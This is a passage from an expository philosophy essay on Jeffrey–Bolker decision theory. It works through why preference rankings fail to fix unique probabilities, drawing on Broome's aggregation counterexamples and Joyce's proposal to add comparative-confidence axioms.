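| C | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.33 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| A or C | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.43 | 0.4 | −0.75 |
| A | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1 |

Both columns of desirabilities rank the propositions in the same order. But under the first probabilities and desirabilities, Eve thinks rejection is more likely than acceptance, while under the second she thinks it is only a third as likely. Under the second, rejection is also twice as far below the status quo in desirability as acceptance is above it, instead of half as far. Asking Eve which of two propositions she would rather learn can't distinguish the two descriptions, even if we ask about parts of A, B and C.

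Eve's preference about a gamble would distinguish the two pairs. Suppose she could have the journal toss a fair coin and accept the paper on heads or reject it on tails. Under the first pair, this gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so she would rather have it than leave things as they are. Under the second, it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25, so she would rather leave things as they are. But Jeffrey's algebra contains no such gamble, and Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey both gave this as the reason their theory fixes the numbers less tightly than others do. The nearest proposition, "heads and accepted, or tails and rejected", is slightly better than T under both pairs.

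### Hopeful and fearful versions of the same agent

The only remaining limit on c in Eve's case is that every new probability must be positive. Since P′ = P(1 + cU), the factor 1 + cU must be positive for each of her desirabilities. The highest is 1, so 1 + c > 0 and c > −1. The lowest is −1/2, so 1 − c/2 > 0 and c < 2. Her other desirabilities lie between these two and add no further condition.

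Any c strictly between −1 and 2 therefore gives a pair that fits her ranking. The probability of acceptance is 0.3(1 + c), so it can be anything strictly between 0 and 0.9. The probability of rejection can be anything between 0 and 0.6, and that of a revision anything between 0.1 and 0.4.

| c | P′(A) | P′(B) | P′(C) | U′(A) | U′(B) | U′(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.39 | −0.34 | 10 | −0.26 |
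| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.11 | −10 | 0.34 | −0.91 |

In the first row, Eve hardly expects acceptance, but it would be wonderful. In the last row, she thinks rejection very unlikely but dreads it, and acceptance would please her only mildly. These seem to be quite different states of mind, yet they go with exactly the same preferences between propositions.

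The exchange also affects what we would ordinarily describe as her attitude to risk. A reader of a 2018 blog post by the AI researcher Abram Demski, *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, noticed that someone whose utility is linear in money can have the same preferences as someone more cautious who has different beliefs. Suppose that a person may receive nothing, £1,000 or £3,000, thinks the three equally likely, and values them at 0, 1 and 3. A second person values them at 0, 1/2 and 3/4, so each extra pound is worth less to him than the last. He also thinks their probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. (Here T does not have desirability 0, so we need the general form of the theorem, in which a, c and d are all 3/7 and b is 0.)

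The first person gives "nothing or £3,000" a desirability of 1.5 and £1,000 a desirability of 1, so he prefers the gamble. The second gives the gamble (1/7 × 0 + 4/7 × 3/4) / (5/7) = 0.6 and £1,000 only 0.5, so he prefers it too. His greater optimism offsets his caution about money. They would disagree about a gamble on a fair coin, because the second person would value an even chance of nothing or £3,000 at 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 he gives £1,000. Another reader of the post compared the exchange to the risk-neutral probabilities that traders use to price derivatives. Traders adjust the probabilities of outcomes so that they can price an asset as if investors did not mind risk.

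### The range of c

The same reasoning works for any agent with T at 0 who is not indifferent between all propositions. Let s be the upper bound of her desirabilities, and let −r be the lower bound, so that s and r are both positive. If c is positive, 1 + cU is smallest at the bottom of the scale, where it is close to 1 − cr, so c can go up to 1/r. If c is negative, it is smallest at the top, so c can go down to −1/s. The permitted range is therefore

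−1/s < c < 1/r.

For Eve, s is 1 and r is 1/2, so the endpoints are again −1 and 2. An endpoint is also permitted if no proposition reaches the corresponding bound.

The choice of unit for U doesn't affect which probabilities we can reach. If we multiply all her desirabilities by 100, the range of c shrinks by a factor of 100. The reachable probabilities depend on how far the best prospect is above the status quo relative to how far the worst is below it. As c approaches 1/r, the probability of a proposition at the top of the scale approaches 1 + s/r times its original value. For acceptance this factor is 3, so its probability rises from 0.3 towards 0.9.

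This range includes numbers other than 0 if s and r are finite. So if an agent's desirabilities are bounded above and below, and she is not indifferent between everything, more than one probability function fits her ranking. Samet and Schmeidler assume that only finitely many consequences matter to the agent, as in Eve's case. A finite list has a best and a worst member, so under that assumption her ranking of propositions never fixes her probabilities.

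If her desirabilities have a lower bound but no upper bound, c cannot be negative, because any negative c would make 1 + cU negative for a sufficiently good prospect. But c can still be positive. With c = 1, for example, desirabilities of 1, 9, 99 and 999 become 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The new scale is bounded above by 1, and no preference has changed. Broome concludes that unbounded desirability need not mean that anything is extremely desirable.

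If her desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, c must be 0. For example, suppose she gives probability 1/4 to gaining 1 and 1/4 to losing 1, 1/8 to gaining 2 and 1/8 to losing 2, and so on. If c were 0.01, the probability of losing 101 would be multiplied by 1 − 1.01, which is negative. If c were −0.01, the same would happen to the probability of gaining 101. Any other nonzero c would make the probability of some large enough gain or loss negative. So her preferences fix her probabilities, and they fix her desirabilities except for the choice of zero and unit, as in Savage's theory.

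In most theories, unbounded utilities lead to the St Petersburg paradox. If there are prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, a theorist can use a series of coin tosses to give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the gamble is infinitely valuable. Jeffrey's theory has no gambles, so the problem does not arise. The total v in the last example is finite, although the desirabilities have no limit. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality could require an agent to have desirabilities like these.

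It is also hard to tell from someone's preferences whether they are of this kind. Such a ranking has no top or bottom, but Broome notes that other rankings also lack them. Suppose the state of the world is again a number between 0 and 1, but a state x is worth 2x − 1 to the agent. Every region has an average strictly between −1 and 1, and for every region there is a better one and a worse one. Setting c to 1 makes her desirabilities unbounded below, because a region near 0 with an average of −0.99 then has desirability −99, but no proposition has a new desirability above 1/2. Setting c to −1 makes them unbounded above and bounded below. No single c makes them unbounded in both directions, so many probability functions still fit her ranking. Jeffrey gave a condition that distinguishes the two kinds of ranking, but Broome finds it intuitively opaque.

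### What stays fixed

Only some features of the numbers on a scale carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mohs' scale of hardness, on which talc is 1 and topaz is 8. These numbers mean only that topaz scratches talc, so any others in the same order would do as well. With lengths, ratios matter too, so we can convert inches to centimetres but cannot add seven to every length. Likewise, a feature of P and U reflects the agent's preferences only if it is the same in every pair that fits those preferences.

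By the formula for P′, the odds of any two propositions change as follows:

P′(X) / P′(Y) = [P(X) / P(Y)] × [1 + cU(X)] / [1 + cU(Y)].

If X and Y are equally desirable, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. So the ranking fixes the relative probabilities of equally desirable propositions. This is expected, because Bolker's test for equal probability works on exactly these propositions. If X or Y is more desirable than the other, a positive c shifts the odds towards it.

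T has U = 0 and always has probability 1, so any proposition exactly as desirable as T must keep its probability. Suppose that someone rolls a die that has nothing to do with Eve's paper, and that she doesn't care how it lands. The proposition "the die shows 1 or 2" has probability 1/3 on every pair. Some propositions that she does care about also keep their probability. One is "the journal asks for a revision, or it accepts the paper and the die shows 1 or 2". The second part has probability 0.1, a third of the probability of acceptance, so the whole has probability 0.4. Its v is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. When c is 1, the probability of a revision falls to 0.2 and that of the second part rises to 0.2, so the total is still 0.4.

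The ranking also determines which of two propositions is more probable in some cases where they are not equally desirable. Suppose we roll a ten-sided die in the same way. The probability that the journal accepts the paper and the die shows 1 is a tenth of the probability of acceptance, so it is less than 0.09 on every pair. The probability of a revision is always more than 0.1. So every probability function that fits Eve's ranking makes a revision more probable, even though she would much rather learn that the paper was accepted and the die showed 1. We can check such a comparison at just the two ends of the range of c, because each probability changes linearly with c.

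Preferences fix the order of desirabilities but not the ratios of the differences between them. On an ordinary utility scale, choosing the numbers for two prospects determines all the others, whereas in Jeffrey's theory we can choose three. For Eve, we can put T at 0, acceptance at any positive number and rejection at any negative one, and exactly one pair of probability and desirability functions will fit. If we choose 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, for example, a revision must have desirability −0.6, and A, B and C must have probabilities 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25. Choosing the third number is therefore the same as choosing c.

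These limits matter to Broome because he wants to prove a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about social preferences. Suppose that society's ranking and each person's ranking satisfy Bolker's axioms, and that society ranks one proposition above another whenever some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Under a weak assumption that people's preferences are independent of each other, Broome can prove that all these rankings agree on the probability of any proposition that everyone ranks level with T. For other propositions, it may be impossible to choose matching probabilities from the permitted ranges. To prove full agreement, he has to assume that each person's desirabilities are unbounded in both directions and that people's preferences are independent in a much stronger sense.

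### Propositions as arrows

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin to the point (P, v), with P on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical. The arrow's slope, v/P, is the proposition's desirability, so Eve prefers propositions with greater slopes. If X and Y are incompatible, the arrow for "X or Y" is the sum of their arrows, found by placing one at the end of the other. Eve's three arrows go to (0.4, −0.2), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.1), and their sum is the arrow for T, which goes to (1, 0).

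Setting c to 1 moves the end of each arrow sideways by its height. The arrow for acceptance moves right from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.3), and the one for rejection moves left from (0.4, −0.2) to (0.2, −0.2). Horizontal arrows do not move, so propositions as desirable as T keep their probabilities. The other arrows change slope, but the order of the slopes stays the same, so no preference changes.

Demski used this picture to explain what he called "Jeffrey–Bolker rotation". He named it after Jeffrey and Bolker because they had seen something similar first, and he credited the idea of the arrows to Scott Garrabrant, who developed it from a 2009 observation by Vladimir Nesov. The title of Demski's post is a pun, since the graph looks like the complex plane, with probability as the real part and v as the imaginary part.

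In his version we turn all the arrows through the same angle. This changes both coordinates, so T no longer has probability 1 or desirability 0. If we then rescale the probabilities so that T has probability 1 again, and move the zero of desirability back to T, an anticlockwise turn of θ has the same effect as setting c to −tan θ. We can turn the arrows as long as none of them reaches the vertical axis, where the probability is zero.

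We can also leave the arrows where they are and move the axis. Eve's arrows form a fan between a slope of −1/2 and a slope of 1. Any line through the origin that stays outside this fan can serve as the line of zero probability, and each such line gives a different c. When the line reaches the lower edge of the fan, c is 2 and rejection has probability zero. At the upper edge, c is −1 and acceptance has probability zero. If an agent's desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, her fan fills the whole right-hand side of the graph, and the vertical axis is the only line that stays outside it. Bolker's (1998) slides for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision* call this case "classic uniqueness" and the other "weird" uniqueness.

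Demski gives an example in which a traveller can take a left or a right path. In one possible world, Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to dangerous badlands (−1). In the other, Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). If she gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, taking the left path has desirability 0.25 and taking the right path −0.25, so she prefers the left.

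We turn the arrows by 30 degrees. The left path now has a desirability of about 0.97 and the right path about 0.29, so she still prefers the left. But the paths and the worlds are no longer independent. Her probability for Left World was one half whichever path she took, and it is now about 0.25 if she goes left and 0.69 if she goes right. Going left is therefore evidence for Right World, where going left is a mistake. The difference in desirability between the two paths has also grown, from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World (Demski gives 0.9, which seems to be a slip). Left World as a whole is as desirable as T, so its overall probability is still one half.

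Demski admits that he has no good intuitive explanation of the traveller's thinking after the turn. He tentatively suggests that she seems to have less control over where she ends up, because her choice is now correlated with which world she is in, and that the larger stakes in Left World make up for this. Two propositions can therefore be independent under one probability–desirability pair and correlated under another that represents the same preferences.

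## The view that non-unique probabilities are acceptable

Bolker and Jeffrey knew that many probability functions can fit the same preference ranking, and they did not regard this as a defect. They attributed it to the absence of gambles from their theory. Rankings without gambles provide less evidence about an agent's beliefs and desires, so anyone who wants a single probability function has to justify asking her to rank gambles as well.

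Jeffrey had a further reason to avoid gambles. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted to handle cases in which the states depend on the acts, and to do so without "causally loaded concepts". Gambles are causal arrangements, so measuring beliefs with them already uses such concepts. One section of *The Logic of Decision* is titled "Our Theory Is Noncausal".

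Joyce rejects Jeffrey's rule as a guide to choice, but he agrees that uniqueness is hard to secure. He explains that to find out from preferences which of two events, X and Y, an agent thinks more likely, a theorist needs two matching prospects. The first must be exactly as good if X happens as the second is if Y happens, and exactly as good if X doesn't happen as the second is if Y doesn't. Bets on a coin and a die can match in this way. But to get a unique probability function, the theorist needs a matching pair for every two events, including events at opposite ends of the agent's preference ranking.

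The economist Peter Fishburn's theory needs what Joyce calls mitigators, which are acts that could offset anything good or bad that might happen. One of Fishburn's axioms implies that for any two events, there is an act that the agent would prefer given the first event to the same act given the second. Joyce takes the first event to be an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes, and the second to be a thousand years of peace and prosperity. According to Joyce, no act meets this condition. Someone with gaps in her preferences could fill them in, but that would not supply such an act. Joyce therefore sees it as an advantage of Bolker's theorem that it makes no essential use of prospects that a reasonable agent might think impossible.

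Some gambles are possible. Eve's editor could decide about her paper by tossing a coin, and we saw that her attitude to a fair toss would distinguish the two descriptions of her. Suppose she thinks the editor might do this, so that "the editor decides by a toss" belongs to her algebra. On the first description, she thinks acceptance and rejection equally likely given a toss, so the proposition has desirability 0.25. The exchange with c = 1 doubles the probability of "toss and accepted" and halves that of "toss and rejected". On the second description, she therefore gives acceptance a probability of 0.8 given a toss, and the proposition has desirability 0.2. Both descriptions rank it above T. Her attitude to the toss distinguishes them only if we tell her that the toss will be fair and she believes us. Savage's theory gets its extra information in a similar way, by assuming that an event has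 the same probability whatever outcomes depend on it.

Demski makes the same point more bluntly in the discussion under *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*. He grants that axioms like Savage's rule out the exchange, but thinks this is cheating. He prefers a theory in which people compare events given their current beliefs, because this is closer to what they actually do than ranking arbitrary probability distributions.

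This defence explains why Savage's theory determines more than Bolker's, but it does not show that there is nothing more to determine. Eve may have a firm opinion about whether the journal is more likely to accept or reject her paper, even though no ranking of propositions would reveal it.

### The spread as imprecise belief

Another defence of non-uniqueness is to take the whole range of pairs as the description of the agent. On this view, Eve's preferences commit her only to a probability of acceptance between 0 and 0.9. Many philosophers already think people's beliefs are often imprecise, and use a set of probability functions to represent them.

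Jeffrey was sympathetic to imprecision in general. In *Decision* he points out that we can judge some propositions true and leave others undecided, and he thinks we can likewise give probabilities to some propositions and none to others. In one of his examples, a smoker suspects that a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The smoker thinks that people with the gene have a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer, while for people without it the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. He may have no idea whether he has the gene. Jeffrey represents him by all the probability functions that agree with these four numbers and give any probability from 0 to 1 to his having the gene. The probability that he continues to smoke can then be anything from 0.5 to 0.9.

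In the smoker's case, we can vary the probabilities and keep the same desirabilities, but each probability function that fits Eve's ranking needs its own desirabilities. For example, combining her second probabilities (0.2 for rejection, 0.6 for acceptance and 0.2 for a revision) with her first desirabilities (−1/2, 1 and −1/3) gives T a desirability of 0.43 and the proposition "the journal asks for a revision, or it accepts the paper and the die shows 1 or 2" a desirability of 0.33. Eve ranks the two equally, so this combination does not fit her preferences.

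If this is imprecision, it is imprecision about beliefs and desires together. We normally expect someone's beliefs to be imprecise because she has little evidence, but Eve's range of probabilities depends partly on how much she wants acceptance and dreads rejection.

### What happens when beliefs change

Non-uniqueness would be easier to accept if it never affected an agent's later preferences. We can test this by changing Eve's beliefs in the same way under both descriptions and checking whether the descriptions still give the same ranking. The calculations below do not come from Jeffrey or the other writers discussed here, but they use only his rules and Eve's numbers.

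The simplest change is learning something for certain. Suppose Eve learns that the journal has not accepted her paper. Her new desirability for any proposition X is her old desirability for "X, and the paper is not accepted". Her new ranking is therefore part of her old one, so any two pairs that agreed before must agree afterwards, however many things she learns for certain. On the first description, T now has desirability −0.43, between a revision at −0.33 and rejection at −0.5. On the second, T has −0.75, a revision −0.5 and rejection −1, which gives the same order.

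Jeffrey thought that people often learn from evidence they cannot fully state. In *Decision* he describes how he and his wife saw a man on Broadway who turned out to be Mayor Dinkins. There were police and cameramen, the man came over to shake hands, and someone gave them badges. They became almost sure who he was, but they could not have listed the sights and sounds that convinced them. Jeffrey developed probability kinematics for such cases. It is a rule for revising beliefs when experience changes some probabilities without making anything certain. Bradley (2007) writes that Jeffrey considered probability kinematics and his decision theory to be his two most important ideas.

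Suppose a friend who works at the journal sounds gloomy on the phone, and Eve's probability of acceptance falls to 0.1. The call tells her nothing about whether rejection or a revision is more likely if the journal does not accept, so by Jeffrey's rule these keep their relative probabilities. On the first description they were 0.4 and 0.3, and they become 0.51 and 0.39. T now has desirability

0.1 × 1 + 0.51 × (−0.5) + 0.39 × (−0.33) ≈ −0.29,

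which is a little above a revision at −0.33. On the second description rejection and revision were equally probable, so each becomes 0.45, and T has desirability

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.63,

which is below a revision at −0.5. If Eve now heard that the journal had asked for a revision, she would be slightly disappointed on the first description and relieved on the second. The two pairs no longer represent the same preferences.

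The two descriptions diverge because a fall to 0.1 is a much bigger change on one than on the other. On the first, the call divides the odds of acceptance by about 3.9, from 3:7 to 1:9. On the second, it divides them by 13.5, from 3:2 to 1:9. A friend's gloomy tone would have to be far stronger evidence to produce the second change in Eve's odds.

We can instead describe the call by its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds of acceptance. On the first description, the factor was 7/27. If we apply the same factor on the second description, the odds of acceptance fall from 3:2 to 7:18, so the probability of acceptance becomes 0.28, with 0.36 each for rejection and a revision. T then has desirability −0.40 and ranks above a revision, at −0.5, as it did on the first description.

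| Change in belief | First pair: P′s for acceptance | First pair: T against revision | Second pair: P′s for acceptance | Second pair: T against revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 > −0.33 | 0.60 | 0 > −0.50 |
| Acceptance set to 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.29 > −0.33 | 0.10 | −0.63 < −0.50 |
| Odds multiplied by 7/27 | 0.10 | −0.29 > −0.33 | 0.28 | −0.40 > −0.50 |

Descriptions that agree on Eve's preferences before the call always agree after it if they are updated by the same Bayes factor. The update multiplies the probability of everything that entails acceptance by one number, leaves the rest unchanged, and then rescales so that the total is 1. The call does not change how good any of these things would be, so their v is multiplied by the same number as their probability. The equation P′ = P + cv therefore still holds for each part, and the rescaling does not affect any comparison.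 If the evidence divides the odds of acceptance by six, Eve is indifferent between T and a revision on every description. If the evidence is weaker she prefers T, and if it is stronger she prefers a revision.

Jeffrey gives both versions of the rule in *Decision*, one for new probabilities and one for factors, and says that they allow for different kinds of indefiniteness. His factors are ratios of new to old probability, here 1/3 for acceptance and 9/7 for everything else. On the second description, these give probabilities that add up to only about 0.71, so we have to rescale them, which gives 0.28 again. The version that uses new probabilities needs definite conditional probabilities, which Eve's ranking does not fix, since the probability of rejection given that the journal does not accept is 4/7 on one description and 1/2 on the other.

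So Jeffrey's two ideas fit together well if experience supplies Bayes factors, and less well if it supplies new probabilities. Someone who accepts non-uniqueness can say that an experience is better described by its strength as evidence, since the resulting probability also depends on the person's earlier one. But if Eve sincerely says after the call that she now gives acceptance a probability of 0.1, and she would be relieved to hear of a revision, we can rule out the first description of her earlier beliefs, which her earlier preferences did not let us do. This relies on her word about a probability, a kind of evidence that Bolker's theorem does not use.

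### Adding up several people's preferences

Non-uniqueness has larger effects when we combine the preferences of several people. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and society's preferences all conform to expected utility theory, and society's preferences respect unanimous ones, then society's utility can be written as the sum of the individuals' utilities. He assumed that everybody knows the probabilities. Later proofs, in the tradition of Savage, allow people to have different probabilities at the outset, but show that under these conditions their probabilities must agree. Broome asked whether the theorem holds in Bolker's framework.

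He begins with four assumptions. The first three, already introduced, are that each person's ranking satisfies Bolker's axioms, that society's ranking does too, and that society respects unanimous preference and indifference. The fourth is that for each person there is at least one proposition that everyone else ranks level with T but she does not.

If we put T at 0 on every scale, it follows that society's value measure is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

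v(society) = e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + … + eₙvₙ,

where all the weights are positive. This looks like Harsanyi's result, but v is probability times desirability. To get society's desirability for a proposition, we divide this sum by society's probability for it. To get a sum of individual desirabilities, we would have to divide each person's term by that person's own probability. The two results are the same if all the probabilities are. Since Bolker's theorem lets us exchange probability for desirability within each ranking, it is enough if we can choose a permitted pair for each person and for society so that all the probabilities match. Broome says that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

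His first counterexample shows that we cannot always do this. The state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, and two people each take the probability of a region to be its length. The first person likes the top half (desirability 1) and dislikes the bottom half (−1). The second likes the middle half and dislikes the two outer quarters. Society's value measure is the average of theirs, but its probabilities differ from theirs.

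| Region | Probability for each person | Society's probability | First person's U | Second person's U | Society's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second quarter | 0.25 | 0.125 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third quarter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top quarter | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For any proposition to which the two people give desirabilities x and y, society's desirability is 2(x + y) / (4 + x − y). This rises whenever x or y rises, so society respects unanimous preferences. But no permitted rescaling of everyone's desirabilities makes society's desirability the sum of the two people's. If one did, the first person's loss would cancel the second person's gain in the second quarter, and the first person's gain would cancel the second person's loss in the top quarter. Society's desirabilities for the bottom and third quarters would then be exact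 opposites, which is possible only if we change nothing but the unit of society's scale. The bottom half is neutral for the second person and has desirability −2/3 for society, so the first person's loss would be 2/3. The top half is also neutral for the second person and has desirability 2/5 for society, so the first person's gain would be 2/5. In the third quarter both people gain, and the second person's gain equals the first person's loss, so society's desirability would be 2/5 + 2/3 = 16/15, but it is 1.

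This example would pose no problem if society also used length as its probability. In Broome's second counterexample, no choice of social ranking helps. Both people prefer high numbers to low ones, and their desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, so each has exactly one probability function. The first person thinks numbers near 1 are up to three times as likely as numbers near 0, and the second thinks the reverse. A social ranking can satisfy Bolker's axioms and respect their unanimous preferences, but since nobody's probabilities can change, we can never make those probabilities agree.

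Broome repairs the theorem by adding the two assumptions mentioned earlier, unbounded desirabilities and a stronger kind of independence. The two counterexamples show that neither is enough without the other. The independence assumption is that for any person and any proposition, there is another proposition that she ranks equally and that everyone else ranks level with T. Broome finds this hard to believe. Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, and for each of them there would have to be something she considers just as bad that everyone else is indifferent to. He also thinks it would be a large coincidence if everybody's desirabilities were unbounded.

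Broome had expected the wider choice of utility functions to make it easier to find a set that adds up, and was surprised that it made it harder. He suspects that in other theories society's preferences have to be utilitarian only because we require them to be consistent, and to respect unanimity, over gambles that could never happen. If so, his result is a reason to be cautious about Harsanyi's theorem rather than an objection to Bolker's theory. He has more confidence in a version of the theorem about what is good for people instead of what they prefer. He thinks that comparisons of how good uncertain prospects are for people already presuppose one probability function for everybody, and then only the weak fourth assumption about independence is needed.

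### Whether the theory describes belief at all

If a theory leaves open whether Eve thinks acceptance is more likely than rejection, it is natural to say that it has not described her beliefs, since most of us would start with questions like this to find out what she believes. One reader of *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* objects that if we begin with only a preference ranking, we can write desirability as a ratio of two quantities, but we have no reason to think the denominator is a probability rather than just a quantity we have chosen to call one.

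The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* raises a related problem for anyone who thinks that degrees of belief are psychologically real. We can also describe an agent who maximises expected utility as maximising some other quantity, with degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability. The realist has to say whether the two descriptions attribute different states of mind to her or are two notations for the same one. The same question arises for hopeful Eve and fearful Eve. If they are one state of mind in two notations, then "acceptance is likelier than rejection" is no more a fact about Eve than the number 0 is a fact about water's freezing point. If they are different states of mind, her preferences do not determine everything she believes.

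Joyce has an argument for the second answer. Suppose a rational agent had only the beliefs about likelihood that her preferences forced on her. If her desires were bounded, she could not have an opinion about which of certain very good and very bad events was likelier. If she came to care more strongly, so that the gap between the best and the worst was relatively larger, she could form one. Joyce thinks this is absurd, because how much we can believe does not depend on how much we want. He imagines a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. She can still think that some events are unlikely and that some things are evidence for others. But she is indifferent between all propositions, so every probability function fits her ranking equally well. Joyce notes that Jeffrey credited the objection to Isaac Levi.

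I find the example convincing, but it refutes only the claim that an agent's beliefs go no further than her preferences require. Bolker and Jeffrey can accept that the Buddhist has beliefs and still hold that nobody could discover them by asking what she would welcome. Savage's method would do no better, since she does not care whether she gets a prize on heads or on tails. The defence of non-uniqueness is therefore strongest as an account of how much preferences can reveal. To say what the agent believes, we need other information, and Joyce proposes getting it from her judgments about which propositions are more likely.

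## Joyce's view: judgments of likelihood need axioms of their own

In "Evidential Decision Theory", chapter 4 of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) calls Bolker's theorem beautiful and finds in it almost none of the defects of Savage's. He blames the problem of non-unique probabilities on the expectation that a theory of rational preference can also serve as a theory of rational belief, not on the theorem itself.

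Joyce's remedy is to give the agent a second ranking, of comparative confidence, which orders propositions by how likely she thinks they are. This ranking obeys its own axioms, and a further condition connects it with her preferences. He proves that the two rankings together determine exactly one probability function, and a desirability function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

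### Why preferences are not enough

Joyce's 2000 paper separates the demands that Jeffrey's theory makes on preferences from those it makes on beliefs. Preferences are rational only if some probability function and desirability function together fit them, which Bolker's axioms guarantee. A confidence ranking is rational only if some probability function fits it. Joyce links the two with a principle he calls Coherence, which says that if every probability function that fits the agent's preferences makes X more probable than Y, then she must be more confident in X than in Y.

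In Eve's case this principle requires very little. Each pair that fits her preferences corresponds to a number c between −1 and 2, and gives rejection (A) a probability of 0.4 − 0.2c, acceptance (B) 0.3 + 0.3c and a revision (C) 0.3 − 0.1c. Some comparisons between the seven propositions built from A, B and C hold by logic alone; for example, "A or B" is at least as likely as A. Beyond these, her preferences settle only that the journal is more likely to decide outright than to ask for a revision, because "A or B" always has a probability above 0.6. Every other comparison can go either way, depending on c.

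Eve could therefore be more confident of acceptance than of rejection, and also more confident that the journal will not accept the paper than that it will not reject it. Her preferences are compatible with each of these opinions, so she does not violate Coherence. But no probability function allows both, because if acceptance is more probable than rejection, then not being rejected is more probable than not being accepted. Joyce proves that the same thing can happen to anyone whose desirabilities have limits. Rational preferences and Coherence together therefore do not ensure that beliefs obey the laws of probability.

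One could block this result by saying that a rational agent has no opinions beyond those her preferences force on her. Joyce argued against this with the example of a Buddhist who has beliefs but no desires. He attributes the idea's former appeal to behaviourists, who held that psychology should deal only with observable quantities, that preferences reduce to behaviour, and that we can understand the rationality of beliefs entirely through their role in producing action. Joyce rejects all three claims, and is amazed that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage built such a good theory on them.

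### Axioms for comparative confidence

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed the basic axioms. The agent can compare any two propositions, her comparisons are transitive, and she is more confident in T than in F. Finally, for any Z incompatible with both X and Y, she must think X at least as likely as Y if and only if she thinks "X or Z" at least as likely as "Y or Z".

This last axiom rules out Eve's odd pair of opinions. If she thinks acceptance likelier than rejection, then adding revision to both sides, she must also think "B or C" (the journal does not reject the paper) likelier than "A or C" (the journal does not accept it). Preferences need not obey a similar axiom, as we saw when comparing averaging with independence.

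Joyce adds a continuity axiom that the mathematician Villegas published in 1964. If, for every n, someone thinks rain tomorrow at least as likely as the bus coming within n minutes, the axiom requires her to think rain at least as likely as the bus coming eventually. Villegas also assumed that any proposition she thinks likelier than F has a more specific version that she thinks less likely than the original but still likelier than F. He proved that under these conditions exactly one probability function fits the confidence ranking.

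Coin tosses show how a ranking by likelihood can yield exact probabilities. Suppose Eve thinks that all 32 sequences of five tosses are equally likely. If she thinks rejection is likelier than any 11 of them together but less likely than any 12, her probability for rejection is between 11/32 and 12/32 (about 0.34 and 0.38). With ten tosses, she might place it between 368 and 369 sequences out of 1,024, which is between 0.359 and 0.361. Each further toss narrows the interval, and only one number lies in all the intervals.

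None of these comparisons involves a gamble or one of Fishburn's mitigators. Eve needs only an opinion about the two events to say whether the asteroid strike is less likely than a thousand years of peace.

### How confidence settles the value of c

Bolker's theorem leaves only c open, so a single probability is enough to find it. Let P and U be any pair that fits the preferences, with T at 0, and let P* be the probability function that fits the confidence ranking. Joyce takes any proposition X for which P(X)U(X) is positive and sets

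c = [P*(X) − P(X)] / [P(X)U(X)].

This is the equation P′ = P + cv from Bolker's uniqueness theorem, solved for c. If Eve's beliefs and preferences fit together, every such X gives the same value of c.

Suppose Eve thinks acceptance and rejection are equally likely. Then 0.3 + 0.3c = 0.4 − 0.2c, so c is 0.2. Rejection and acceptance each have probability 0.36, and a revision has 0.28. Dividing v by these probabilities gives desirabilities of about −0.56 for rejection, 0.83 for acceptance and −0.36 for a revision. We can still multiply all three desirabilities by the same positive number or add the same number to all three, but we can no longer change the probabilities and adjust the desirabilities to compensate.

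This works because the two propositions differ in desirability. Learning that Eve thinks two faces of a die equally likely would not help if she were indifferent between them, because her preferences already determine the relative probabilities of propositions she likes equally. A judgment that one proposition is more likely than another only narrows the range of c.

| c | Eve's order, from most to least likely | Probability of acceptance |
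|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | Rejection, revision, acceptance | 0 to 0.3 |
| Between 0 and 0.2 | Rejection, acceptance, revision | 0.3 to 0.36 |
| 0.2 | Rejection and acceptance equal, then revision | 0.36 |
| Between 0.2 and 1 | Acceptance, rejection, revision | 0.36 to 0.6 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Acceptance, revision, rejection | 0.6 to 0.9 |

If Eve says she thinks acceptance is most likely and a revision least likely, the probability of acceptance must be between 0.36 and 0.6. If she adds that acceptance is more likely than a ten-sided die landing on a number from 1 to 4, but less likely than it landing on a number from 1 to 5, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.5, and c is between one third and two thirds.

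### Beliefs that do not fit the preferences

The table omits two of the six possible orders, those in which Eve thinks a revision is the most likely result. Suppose she gives a revision probability 0.5, acceptance 0.3 and rejection 0.2. These numbers obey all the laws of probability, and nobody would call her beliefs irrational in themselves. But a revision is more likely than acceptance only if c is below 0, and acceptance is more likely than rejection only if c is above 0.2, so no value of c gives her both opinions.

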